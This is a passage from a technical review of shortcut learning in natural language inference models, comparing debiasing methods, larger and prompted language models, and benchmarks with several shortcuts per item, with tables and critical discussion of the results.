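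A weak learner that gets most pairs right removes a lot of training signal. Suppose it is right on 63% of pairs and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Reweighting then puts 92% of the total weight on the 37% of pairs it got wrong. Mislabeled pairs will be overrepresented in that 37%, because the weak learner is counted as wrong when it predicts their true labels.

To recover some of the lost signal, Utama and colleagues flatten the weak learner's probabilities as training goes on:

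b_j → b_j^α / Σ_k b_k^α

During training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. A pair whose correct label has a probability of 0.95 starts with a weight of 0.05 and ends with about 0.10. When α fell to zero in a paraphrase task, the challenge score dropped back to that of an ordinary model. BERT can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training after avoiding it for most of the run.

### Comparison with naming the overlap shortcut

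The table gives HANS accuracy in percent. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI. The scores for the named shortcut come from earlier papers, and the others are averages over five runs.

| Loss | HANS, overlap named | HANS, weak learner | HANS, weak learner with flattening | MultiNLI, weak learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 80.7 |
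| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 83.9 |

The weak learner is never more than 2.0 points behind the named shortcut, and most of the gaps are small enough to be seed noise. A researcher who has never heard of the overlap shortcut can therefore still get most of the HANS gain, but accuracy on MultiNLI falls. Product of experts lost 3.8 points with the weak learner, 2.2 more than with the named shortcut, and flattening recovered only 1.2 of them. Confidence regularization lost only 0.6.

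They tested the debiased models on only one NLI challenge set, HANS. For a broader check, they used four other NLI datasets, the same four on which all the single-shortcut models in the *Empirical Study* lost accuracy on average. The changes below are in percentage points, for models trained with confidence regularization.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Overlap named | Weak learner | Weak learner with flattening |
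|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The weak learner didn't lower any of the four scores and raised them by about 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the named shortcut. Utama and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't learning other unwanted patterns. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because SICK accounts for most of the average gain, and the diagnostic set has only about 1,100 pairs, so a gain of 0.4 or 0.5 points on it is about five pairs. A model could also still rely on giveaway words and do well on these datasets if the words are rarer there or point to the right label. The hypothesis-only hard subset would have been a better test.

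On paraphrase identification, reweighting against the weak learner had a larger effect than naming the overlap shortcut, and may have overcorrected. On a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, reweighting against the weak learner raised the F1 score for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9, while naming the shortcut raised it to 51.2. But the score for true paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 43.7 with the weak learner, and rose slightly with the named shortcut.

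Small networks used as weak learners can overcorrect in the same way, as TinyBERT did in Rajaee and colleagues' experiment. *Mixed Capacity Ensembles* also tests on a set of hypothesis-only hard pairs, whereas the other papers test only on HANS.

### How weak the weak learner should be

The method can remove several shortcuts only if the weak learner learns all of them, which is harder than it sounds. In the earlier illustration, for example, cue A is right 90% of the time and cue B 80%, independently of each other.

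If the weak learner uses both cues and its probabilities are accurate, it gives its answer a probability of 97% when the cues agree and 69% when they disagree. Reweighting against those probabilities makes both cues useless, as intended. But suppose the weak learner has learned only A and always gives A's answer a probability of 95%. B is still right 80% of the time in the reweighted data, so the main model can still rely on it. A is now right only 32% of the time, which makes it evidence for the opposite label. A weak learner that is both narrow and overconfident therefore has the same effect as debiasing against a single named shortcut, but also overcorrects for that shortcut. This is a particular risk for Utama and colleagues' method because it selects for confidence.

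To check whether their weak learners pick up more than one shortcut, the researchers trained ten on different samples and tested them on MultiNLI pairs that a simple overlap classifier or a hypothesis-only classifier gets right (easy) or wrong (hard). The table shows the range of their accuracies in percent.

| Classifier that defines the split | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 79–85 | 56–59 |
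| Hypothesis-only | 72–77 | 48–50 |

One other weak learner failed to train and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample. The gaps between easy and hard pairs suggest that the weak learners use both kinds of cue, but they don't prove it, because fully trained models show a gap too. Ordinary BERT scored 20 points lower on the hard pairs in *HypoNLI* than on the easy ones. The weak learners got about half of the hypothesis-hard pairs right, well above the one third expected from guessing, so they must have learned something besides hypothesis cues, and some of it may be legitimate.

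A stronger weak learner will learn more shortcuts, but also more of the task itself. The main model then learns less from the pairs that the weak learner solves without shortcuts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, measured the effect of the bias-only model's size. They named the shortcuts, but the same question applies to any weak learner. For each shortcut, they collected the training pairs with that feature, trained bias-only models of several sizes on them, and used each model with product of experts. The table gives the results for pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. The challenge set consists of such pairs that are not labeled entailment.

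| Bias-only model | MultiNLI, matched | Challenge set | Standard deviation on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 38.9 | 1.8 |
| BERT-tiny | 80.0 | 45.3 | 3.2 |
| BERT-mini | 80.7 | 43.0 | 3.8 |
| BERT-small | 82.0 | 40.7 | 1.7 |
| BERT-medium | 82.0 | 36.8 | 0.9 |
| BERT-base | 82.7 | 37.8 | 5.2 |

The smallest BERT worked best here. For fact verification, where a model judges a claim against a piece of evidence, the best size depended on the shortcut. BERT-base was the best bias-only model for cues in the claim, raising the challenge score from 82.5% to 89.8%, and BERT-tiny was the best for cues in the evidence. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model had only three runs, and the scores for BERT-tiny and BERT-mini are well within each other's spread. But no size was best throughout, which is a problem for a method that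 relies on a single weak learner to cover every shortcut.

Among the BERT bias-only models, the smallest lowered MultiNLI accuracy the most (3.8 points) and the largest lowered it the least (1.1). This is contrary to what Zhao and colleagues expected, which was that oversized bias-only models would damage overall performance by taking valid features away from the main model. One possible reason is that a larger bias-only model also learns the exceptions, such as which high-overlap pairs are not entailments. Once it gets those pairs right, product of experts stops emphasizing them in the main model's training, which becomes more like ordinary training.

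They then combined the best bias-only model for each shortcut and got 70.6% on HANS, compared with 63.1% for ordinary BERT. They present this as an improvement over confidence regularization, but that method scored 70.5% on HANS and was 3.3 points better on MultiNLI. A more useful finding is that adding the bias-only model for negation sometimes lowered the HANS score. HANS doesn't test negation in the hypothesis, so this is a small case of negative transfer. A weak learner that absorbs many cues at once could cause the same problem unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues leave such conflicts between shortcuts to future work.

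### Keeping the shortcuts and changing how they combine

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, don't try to remove shortcuts during training. They give BERT several final classifiers, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given pair:

p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) p_k(y | x)

Here p_k is the prediction of expert k and π_k is its weight. An added penalty increases when the router gives different pairs in a batch similar expert weights, which is meant to push the experts toward different features. For each pair, the penalty excludes the eight most similar pairs so that several pairs can share an expert.

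At test time they discard the router's weights, on the grounds that its favorite expert may depend on a shortcut that no longer works. One replacement is a plain average. The other is more pessimistic. For each label it takes the lowest probability that any expert gives, then picks the label for which this lowest value is highest:

ŷ = argmax_y min_k p_k(y | x)

Suppose that three experts give entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). Entailment has the highest average, at 0.52. The lowest probabilities for the three labels are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, so the pessimistic rule picks neutral. One expert that gives a label a very low probability can prevent the rule from picking it, which helps if most of the experts have learned the same shortcut and one hasn't.

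Honda and colleagues used ten experts and chose every setting on ordinary MultiNLI data. They also reran earlier methods under the same restriction. The scores are means over five runs, with standard deviations for HANS.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 | 55.2 ± 4.2 |
| Experts, router's weights | 84.4 | 59.4 ± 5.5 |
| Experts, plain average | 83.0 | 63.6 ± 5.7 |
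| Experts, pessimistic rule | 81.0 | 67.2 ± 4.6 |
| Weak learner, confidence regularization with flattening | 84.5 | 63.7 ± 2.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.7 | 57.3 ± 2.2 |

Just Train Twice is another method that needs no list of shortcuts. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

The pessimistic rule's gain of 12 points over ordinary BERT is too large to be noise. Its lead of 3.5 points over the weak-learner method could be noise, and it comes with a 3.5-point loss on MultiNLI. Honda and colleagues argue that earlier methods do little for robustness unless they are tuned on a challenge set. That is true of most of the methods they reran, but the weak learner is an exception on HANS. It gained 8.5 points in their rerun and 5.6 in the original paper, and its final score was lower than in the original only because their ordinary BERT started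 lower. On the paraphrase challenge set, however, the weak learner reduced accuracy from 36.7% to 31.0%.

An advantage of their design is that it keeps the router, so a user can still apply its weights to ordinary data without losing accuracy. The router's penalty value could be used to decide when to apply them, since it can be computed without labels and averaged 0.02 on MultiNLI and 0.63 on HANS. But HANS pairs come from templates and look alike, so a high value may reflect repetitive text rather than a failing shortcut.

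HANS is again the only NLI challenge set, so the effect on giveaway words is unknown. The fact verification results offer a hint, because the shortcut there is a set of phrases in the claim, such as "did not", much like the hypothesis-only shortcut in NLI. Changing the weights raised the fact verification challenge scores by only 1.9 to 3.3 points, compared with 7.8 on HANS for the pessimistic rule. Honda and colleagues suggest that BERT's final layer is too abstract to separate such local cues. The same expert handled "did not", "does not" and "to be". Combining the experts differently will not help if they all learn the same giveaway words.

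### Making single cues less dependable

Several methods from 2025 change the training so that no cue is always available or always sufficient. *MiMu* calibrates the model to keep it from being too confident in a shortcut, and randomly masks attention so that the model can't always rely on the same words. It is one of the few methods designed for several shortcuts at once, but the experiment on strong and weak shortcuts that motivates it used images. That experiment doesn't show whether a strong text shortcut, such as word overlap, hides a weaker one in the same way.

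Interpolated learning mixes the model's internal representation of a typical training pair with that of a less typical pair with the same label, where the shortcut fails. The model then has to find features the two pairs share. Divergence-based regularization masks words that seem to act as shortcuts and penalizes the model if its prediction changes much.

Both methods still need a way to identify the atypical pairs or the suspicious words. Masking works better for giveaway words than for word overlap, because hiding a word that the two sentences share may also hide the content that makes the entailment true.

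### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to propose shortcuts, so researchers can read and check the list before debiasing. GPT-4o saw small batches from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, without labels, and wrote each pattern as a rule in code that is true or false for any pair. Repairing faulty rules and merging duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 172. From the rules that were associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data, they chose the ten best for editing experiments. A second language model checked that the edits kept the correct label, and a rule counted as used only if the classifier's confidence dropped by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

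The odds ratio in the table is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present. The next column gives the percentage-point change in BERT's probability for that label after the edits.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
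| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
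| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Some of the word lists are longer than shown. The pipeline found the overlap, negation and length shortcuts that took researchers several years to document, and the API calls cost under $10.

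The result in the last row is the least certain. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses this pattern, even though it has the highest odds ratio. But removing it changed BERT's predictions about as much as removing ordinary negation did. The test had only 27 distinct pairs and, by their estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the evidence doesn't settle whether BERT uses the pattern.

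In the overlap results, the model's confidence could drop even if it used no shortcut. Rewriting an entailed pair so that the sentences share fewer words usually means paraphrasing one of them, and the model then has to recognize the paraphrase. Each edit also removes all the listed patterns in a pair at once, so a drop credited to one pattern may be partly due to another. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 NLI edits kept the correct label. The other five included subtle shifts toward neutral.

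As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on sentiment classifiers. Words like "superb" strongly predict a positive review, but removing them while keeping the sentiment changed the predictions by less than a point. The test can therefore rule out a pattern that would count as a shortcut on statistics alone.

Training BERT against the confirmed patterns with product of experts and label balancing raised its HANS score by 12.6 points. The next table shows where that gain came from, as the percentage of non-entailments classified correctly. Accuracy on entailments stayed above 97%, unlike in the TinyBERT experiment.

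| HANS rule | BERT, ordinary | BERT, debiased | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 55.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 | 19.3 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 34.7 | 40.7 | 55.2 |

All three improved in both models, although BERT's lexical overlap score has a standard deviation of 18.5 points over three runs.

Much of BERT's gain doesn't seem to depend on finding the right patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the ten rules with the ten single words most associated with a label, product of experts still raised the HANS score to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for the rules without label balancing. A single word can't express overlap between two sentences, so the gain may be positive transfer from giveaway words to the overlap shortcut, like the gain He and colleagues saw. It could also come from the changed loss itself. The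 single-word version ran with only one seed, which is too few to tell.

Neutral MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation, which wrongly suggests contradiction, provide better evidence that the method reduces more than one shortcut. Product of experts with label balancing raised BERT's accuracy on these pairs from 62.1% to 73.2% and RoBERTa's from 71.3% to 77.0%. There are only 87 such pairs, so BERT's gain is about ten pairs. That gain is still well outside the variation between runs, but RoBERTa's is not. HANS and this group both test shortcuts on the list, so improving on both doesn't show whether the method reduces reliance on cues the list missed.

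The paper measures off-target effects on SNLI and ANLI, a dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model over three rounds. Under product of experts, BERT's SNLI accuracy barely changed, and RoBERTa's rose by at most 0.4 points, less than its standard deviation. Just Train Twice, tested in the same experiments, lowered SNLI accuracy by 4.7 points for BERT and 2.4 for RoBERTa. It also raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. On this evidence, using a checked list is safer than treating every early mistake as a sign of a shortcut.

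ANLI was too hard for these models to be informative. With product of experts, BERT scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds, all below the one third expected from guessing. A method aimed only at negation scored 23.2%, 28.3% and 30.0%, so removing overlap and length patterns as well made no visible difference. RoBERTa also scored below one third.

Ravuru and Srivastava also measured how much debiasing weakened the effect of the edits. Product of experts cut that effect by 52% on average, with a large spread between seeds. Fine-tuning BERT on groups balanced by pattern and label cut it by 62%, but raised the HANS score by only 4.4 points, less than half as much as product of experts did. Relying less on the listed patterns in ordinary pairs evidently doesn't guarantee better answers on HANS, where overlap is complete and the patterns mislead most. The list also leaves out anything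 a short rule can't express, such as a topic or writing style that happens to go with one label.

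## Larger models, broader training data and several shortcuts at once

In the *Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues also tried a better pretrained model and a wider mix of training data, neither of which targets a shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models trained on MultiNLI alone, followed by one trained on four NLI datasets together. The results are from 2020, and the models are tiny by current standards.

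| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| *HypoNLI* | 73.9 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| Lexically misleading | 65.4 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| Swap | 82.6 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Stress tests | 63.5 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.1 |
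| Average of the seven | 72.4 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 87.7 |

### Better pretrained models

Going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised the score on every test, and the average rose from 72.4% to 81.5%. None of the six BERT models debiased against a single shortcut improved on every test. Ordinary RoBERTa-base scored 72.0% on HANS, a point above the best of those six, and also beat BERT-base on both hypothesis-only tests.

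Size accounts for less than half of the gain. RoBERTa-base, which has nearly the same design as BERT-base but had much more pretraining, scored 5.4 points higher. RoBERTa-large added another 3.7 points.

The gains also look like general improvement at the task. RoBERTa-large made 39% fewer errors than BERT-base on MultiNLI and 33% fewer on the challenge tests, so misleading pairs remained about as hard relative to ordinary ones.

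Alavi compared six pretrained image networks on the bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. When both shortcuts were misleading, accuracy rose from 54.7% for the smallest network to 85.4% for the largest. The smallest network reached 97.1% when both shortcuts were removed in training. Removing the shortcuts worked better than using a larger network, at least in a case where someone knew what they were and could edit them exactly.

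### Merging datasets

The four merged datasets were MultiNLI, SNLI, ANLI and Diverse NLI, which consists of sentence pairs automatically converted from data for other language tasks. Training RoBERTa-base on all four raised the challenge average from 77.8% to 80.7% and lowered none of the seven scores.

Part of that gain comes from familiarity with the data, since Hard SNLI consists of SNLI pairs and a model trained on SNLI should do better on it whether or not it relies on shortcuts. Excluding Hard SNLI, the average still rises by 2.4 points.

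Some datasets helped more than others. Adding SNLI to MultiNLI raised the average to 79.4%. Adding the 250,000 pairs of Diverse NLI then left it at 79.3%, although the HANS score rose by 1.8 points. The 163,000 pairs of ANLI brought it to 80.7%. A model trained only on ANLI averaged just 70.2%, so ANLI seems to help by supplying kinds of pairs that the other datasets lack. Giving the smaller or better datasets more weight didn't raise the average any further.

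Merging the datasets helped the larger model less on HANS. RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% there after training on MultiNLI alone and 79.6% after training on all four datasets, although merging raised its score on each hypothesis-only test by more than 4 points.

Adding training data doesn't broaden it if the new examples resemble the old ones, as *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* illustrates. The study used one copy of Llama-2-7B to write new pairs in the style of MultiNLI, then further trained another copy on them. Among the generated entailments, 3.9% had complete word overlap, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI. But complete overlap also became more common among the other pairs, so its link with entailment hardly changed. Entailments made up 92% of the fully overlapping pairs in the generated data and 90% in MultiNLI.

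The generated pairs didn't always lower HANS scores, but in most settings the same number of original MultiNLI pairs helped more or did less harm. When the researchers chose generated pairs so that overlapping pairs were always entailments, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples fell toward zero.

### Large language models, one shortcut at a time

A large language model can do NLI from instructions alone, without fine-tuning on an NLI dataset. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models, all now several generations old. Their Shortcut Suite has 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs and six sets with one shortcut each. Three sets come from HANS, and a fourth adds a true statement containing a negation. The position set adds a phrase such as "red is red" five times at different places, and the style set rewrites premises in a biblical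 style.

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of the models when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first, with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, reasoning | Gemini-Pro, direct | Gemini-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 85.6 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 72.7 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 94.6 |
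| Subsequence, non-entailment | 73.5 | 61.3 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 80.0 | 94.0 | 47.2 | 58.9 |
| Negation | 54.3 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 65.2 |
| Position | 67.4 | 75.2 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| Style | 70.0 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. It reduced that reliance on the negation and position sets, but GPT-4's accuracy fell 12 points on the subsequence non-entailments. Gemini-Pro improved on those, but its accuracy on the matching entailments fell from 88.6% to 65.9%, so it had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment".

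The low negation scores are as hard to interpret as those on the older negation stress test, and one of the added statements, "and history never change", isn't even a necessary truth.

They also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. With three examples in the prompt, Llama-2 got 75% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right at 7 billion parameters, 49% at 13 billion and 4% at 70 billion. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, cite several studies with similar findings and suggest that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including misleading regularities.

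This pattern is not general. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 13-billion-parameter one on the subsequence and constituent sets. ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model tested, got none of the HANS non-entailments right when given examples, while GPT-4 was the most robust model overall.

Later models show the opposite trend. *Lost in Inference* found that when the prompt included examples, Llama 3.1's accuracy on HANS rose with model size, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Leaked test data is unlikely to explain the rise, because a search of the pretraining text of two other models with the same design found almost nothing from HANS.

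Large models can also learn shortcuts that nobody had listed for BERT. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned on MultiNLI and other NLI datasets do poorly on pairs where word frequency points to the wrong answer.

### What fine-tuning does to the errors

Alavi tested three fine-tuned models and one prompted model on both HANS and the Shortcut Suite. The last column of the table gives the lowest score on any of the six shortcut sets.

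| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | Worst shortcut set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 84.6 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 99.0 | 36.4 | 53.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, fine-tuned | 90.2 | 99.8 | 54.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 73.8 | 75.5 | 88.9 | 49.4 |

All three fine-tuned models still make nearly all their HANS errors in the direction of the overlap shortcut, though the better models make fewer errors. The prompted model errs more on the entailments. This difference fits Rajaee and colleagues' evidence that BERT acquires the overlap shortcut during fine-tuning.

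But the prompted model's worst score, 49.4%, is the lowest in the table. That score must come from the negation, position or style set, because the model got at least 69.6% right on every part of HANS. On HANS alone, it would have looked like the most robust of the four models.

Debiasing seems to help better models less. Training on all 12 of Alavi's kinds of rewritten pairs raised BERT's HANS score by 5.7 points but DeBERTa's by only 2.0. The training still made DeBERTa's predictions more stable. Harmless rewrites changed 3.9% of them, down from 5.5%.

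### Five shortcuts in every item

All those tests vary one shortcut at a time. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs*, put five in each item, all favoring entailment:

- the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise
- the two sentences share over 80% of their words
- they score above 0.88 on an automatic measure of similar meaning
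- one of them has a speculative word, such as "might"
- the premise gives a person a stereotypically male job, and the hypothesis calls someone "he"

The last is a social stereotype, which matters here only because it pushes a model toward a label. The shortcuts on the list are also not all independent, since sentences that share most of their words will usually score as similar in meaning too.

Sun and colleagues filled four pairs of templates with 30 unisex names, 87 jobs and 200 pairs of verb phrases. A program then kept only items with all five features, which left 12,000 items split equally among the three labels. In one entailment item, the premise is about a plumber named Noah, who builds furniture from recycled wood to decorate the home and save money. The hypothesis is "He might build furniture to decorate the home and save costs."

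The table shows percent accuracy with no examples in the prompt. The last two columns are scores on the five-shortcut items after correcting the model's output.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Five shortcuts | Batch calibration | Four shortcuts subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 84.5 | 83.8 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 75.4 | 38.0 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 52.1 |
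| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 80.8 | 34.2 | 40.3 | 54.8 |

Qwen3-8B did barely better than a model that always gives the same answer. All four models made most of their errors on neutral and contradiction items, as intended.

Three examples in the prompt helped a little, raising ChatGPT-4o to 51.2% and Llama 3.1 70B to 42.1%. On HANS, they raised Llama 3.1 70B from 75.4% to 89.0%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 70B instead fell from about 56% to 51%, which is another reason not to generalize from the older models.

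A 2026 revision, retitled *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, adds newer models and a dataset with three shortcuts per item. Qwen3-235B scored 76.2% on HANS, 68.6% on items with three shortcuts and 53.2% on items with five.

These raw scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on HANS but only 33% when there are three equally common labels. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the three results are 52%, 53% and 30%. On this rough scale, the whole drop comes between three and five shortcuts, with none between HANS and three.

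### Correcting the output, and reasoning

Sun and colleagues' own correction needs no training. For each shortcut b, they take 15 MultiNLI pairs that have the feature, with equally common labels, and average the model's predictions. Without a bias, that average should be one third for each label, so they treat the difference as the effect of the shortcut:

E_b = (average prediction on pairs with b) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

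They then subtract a weighted sum of these effects from the prediction p for a new pair:

corrected p = p − Σ_b λ_b E_b, over the shortcuts b present in the pair

They choose the weights λ so that predictions are even on 90 more pairs, each with at least two shortcuts. They assume that the effects are additive, so they don't need to measure every combination.

On 3,000 balanced pairs with short hypotheses, ChatGPT-4o answered entailment 43.7% of the time, neutral 21.7% and contradiction 34.4%. If its average probabilities matched those shares, E_b would be about +0.10 for entailment, −0.12 for neutral and +0.01 for contradiction. With only 15 pairs, sampling error can be nearly as large as the effect.

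The correction in the table covers every shortcut except the job stereotype. It raised scores by 9.8 to 20.6 points and barely changed MultiNLI accuracy. When only three of the shortcuts were known, the scores were 1.3 to 8.1 points lower.

These gains don't show that the method removed the shortcuts one by one, because every shortcut in these items favors entailment, and any change that makes a model answer entailment less often will tend to help. Batch calibration, which subtracts the model's average output over a batch of test items, uses no information about shortcuts. It still achieved most of the same gain for ChatGPT-4o, though much less for Qwen3-8B.

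For Qwen3-235B in the revision, the best of four existing debiasing methods raised the five-shortcut score only from 53.2% to 54.8%.

Reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering, helped much more on the set with three shortcuts than on the set with five. With three, GPT-5.1 rose from 70.7% to 87.9%, which removes well over half of its errors. With five, it rose from 55.8% to 57.1%. Sun and colleagues describe the gains from reasoning as small, which is true only of the second result. Stronger models have come out since, so neither score shows the limit of current models.

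### Whether the answers are really wrong

The five-shortcut scores depend on a disputable rule about pronouns. In one item, the premise describes a judge named Emerson studying the details of a new exhibit at an art gallery, and the hypothesis is "He could consider the intricate details of the art exhibit." The item is labeled neutral because the premise doesn't give Emerson's gender.

A reader could reasonably disagree. In NLI, both sentences are normally assumed to describe the same situation, so "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise about two dogs running, even though other pets exist. Emerson is the only person mentioned, so "he" most naturally means Emerson, and on that reading the hypothesis follows.

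A model that always reads the pronoun this way will get every neutral item wrong, so it can't score above 66.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 57.1% with reasoning, which is below that ceiling. Reasoning is unlikely to help much if it leads the model to the same sensible reading of "he".

The same explanation can't account for GPT-5.1's 87.9% accuracy on items with three shortcuts. If a third of those items are neutral, GPT-5.1 must have got at least 64% of the neutral ones right.

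Some contradiction labels are doubtful too. In one premise, Liam declares that delivering 30 food boxes by a certain date "would organize holiday meals", but only 11 boxes arrive. The hypothesis that "He would organize holiday meals after delivering 30 food boxes" by that date is labeled a contradiction, but it can also be read as a conditional that the premise supports. Three members of the team checked the verb phrases, but labels from outside annotators would better show how people read the finished items.

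*Lost in Inference* examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MultiNLI predictions that counted as errors and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer.

The pronoun rule doesn't explain everything, though. In a separate check with balanced labels, GPT-5.1 answered entailment 58.9% of the time when a man had a stereotypically male job and 36.0% of the time when he had a stereotypically female one. The job would make no difference if the model were only resolving a pronoun. The other features had smaller effects on GPT-5.1. A third of its answers should have been entailment, but high overlap raised the share to 43.1%, and short hypotheses and speculative words each raised it to about 39%.

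The 12,000 items are also repetitive. The 8,000 entailment and neutral items share 100 pairs of verb phrases, so each pair appears about 80 times. As with HANS, a model that misreads one phrase will probably get many items wrong.

### Robustness to several shortcuts and transfer between them

A high score on items with five shortcuts shows that a model can resist them together, but it doesn't show how removing one shortcut affects reliance on the others. The gains from better models and merged data don't show this either, because RoBERTa-large differs from BERT-base in far more than its use of overlap, and merging datasets weakens an unknown mixture of cues. The comparison between subtracting three shortcuts and subtracting four comes closer to measuring this effect, but every item still contains all five, so it measures how much covering one more shortcut helps.

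The test with opposed shortcuts is more informative. Sun and colleagues found that when the shortcuts in an item favor different labels, their effects partly cancel. Alavi's additive rule predicts this, and it also implies that correcting for only one of two opposed shortcuts could make right answers wrong. For example, an item might have high overlap and also describe a man in a stereotypically female job, which pushes the model toward contradiction. If the two effects offset each other, correcting for overlap alone could change a right answer to contradiction.

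Sun and colleagues' method could test this directly, because it estimates each shortcut's effect separately. A researcher could subtract only the overlap effect, then check whether the model's answers follow the stereotype more often than before on items where the shortcuts oppose each other.
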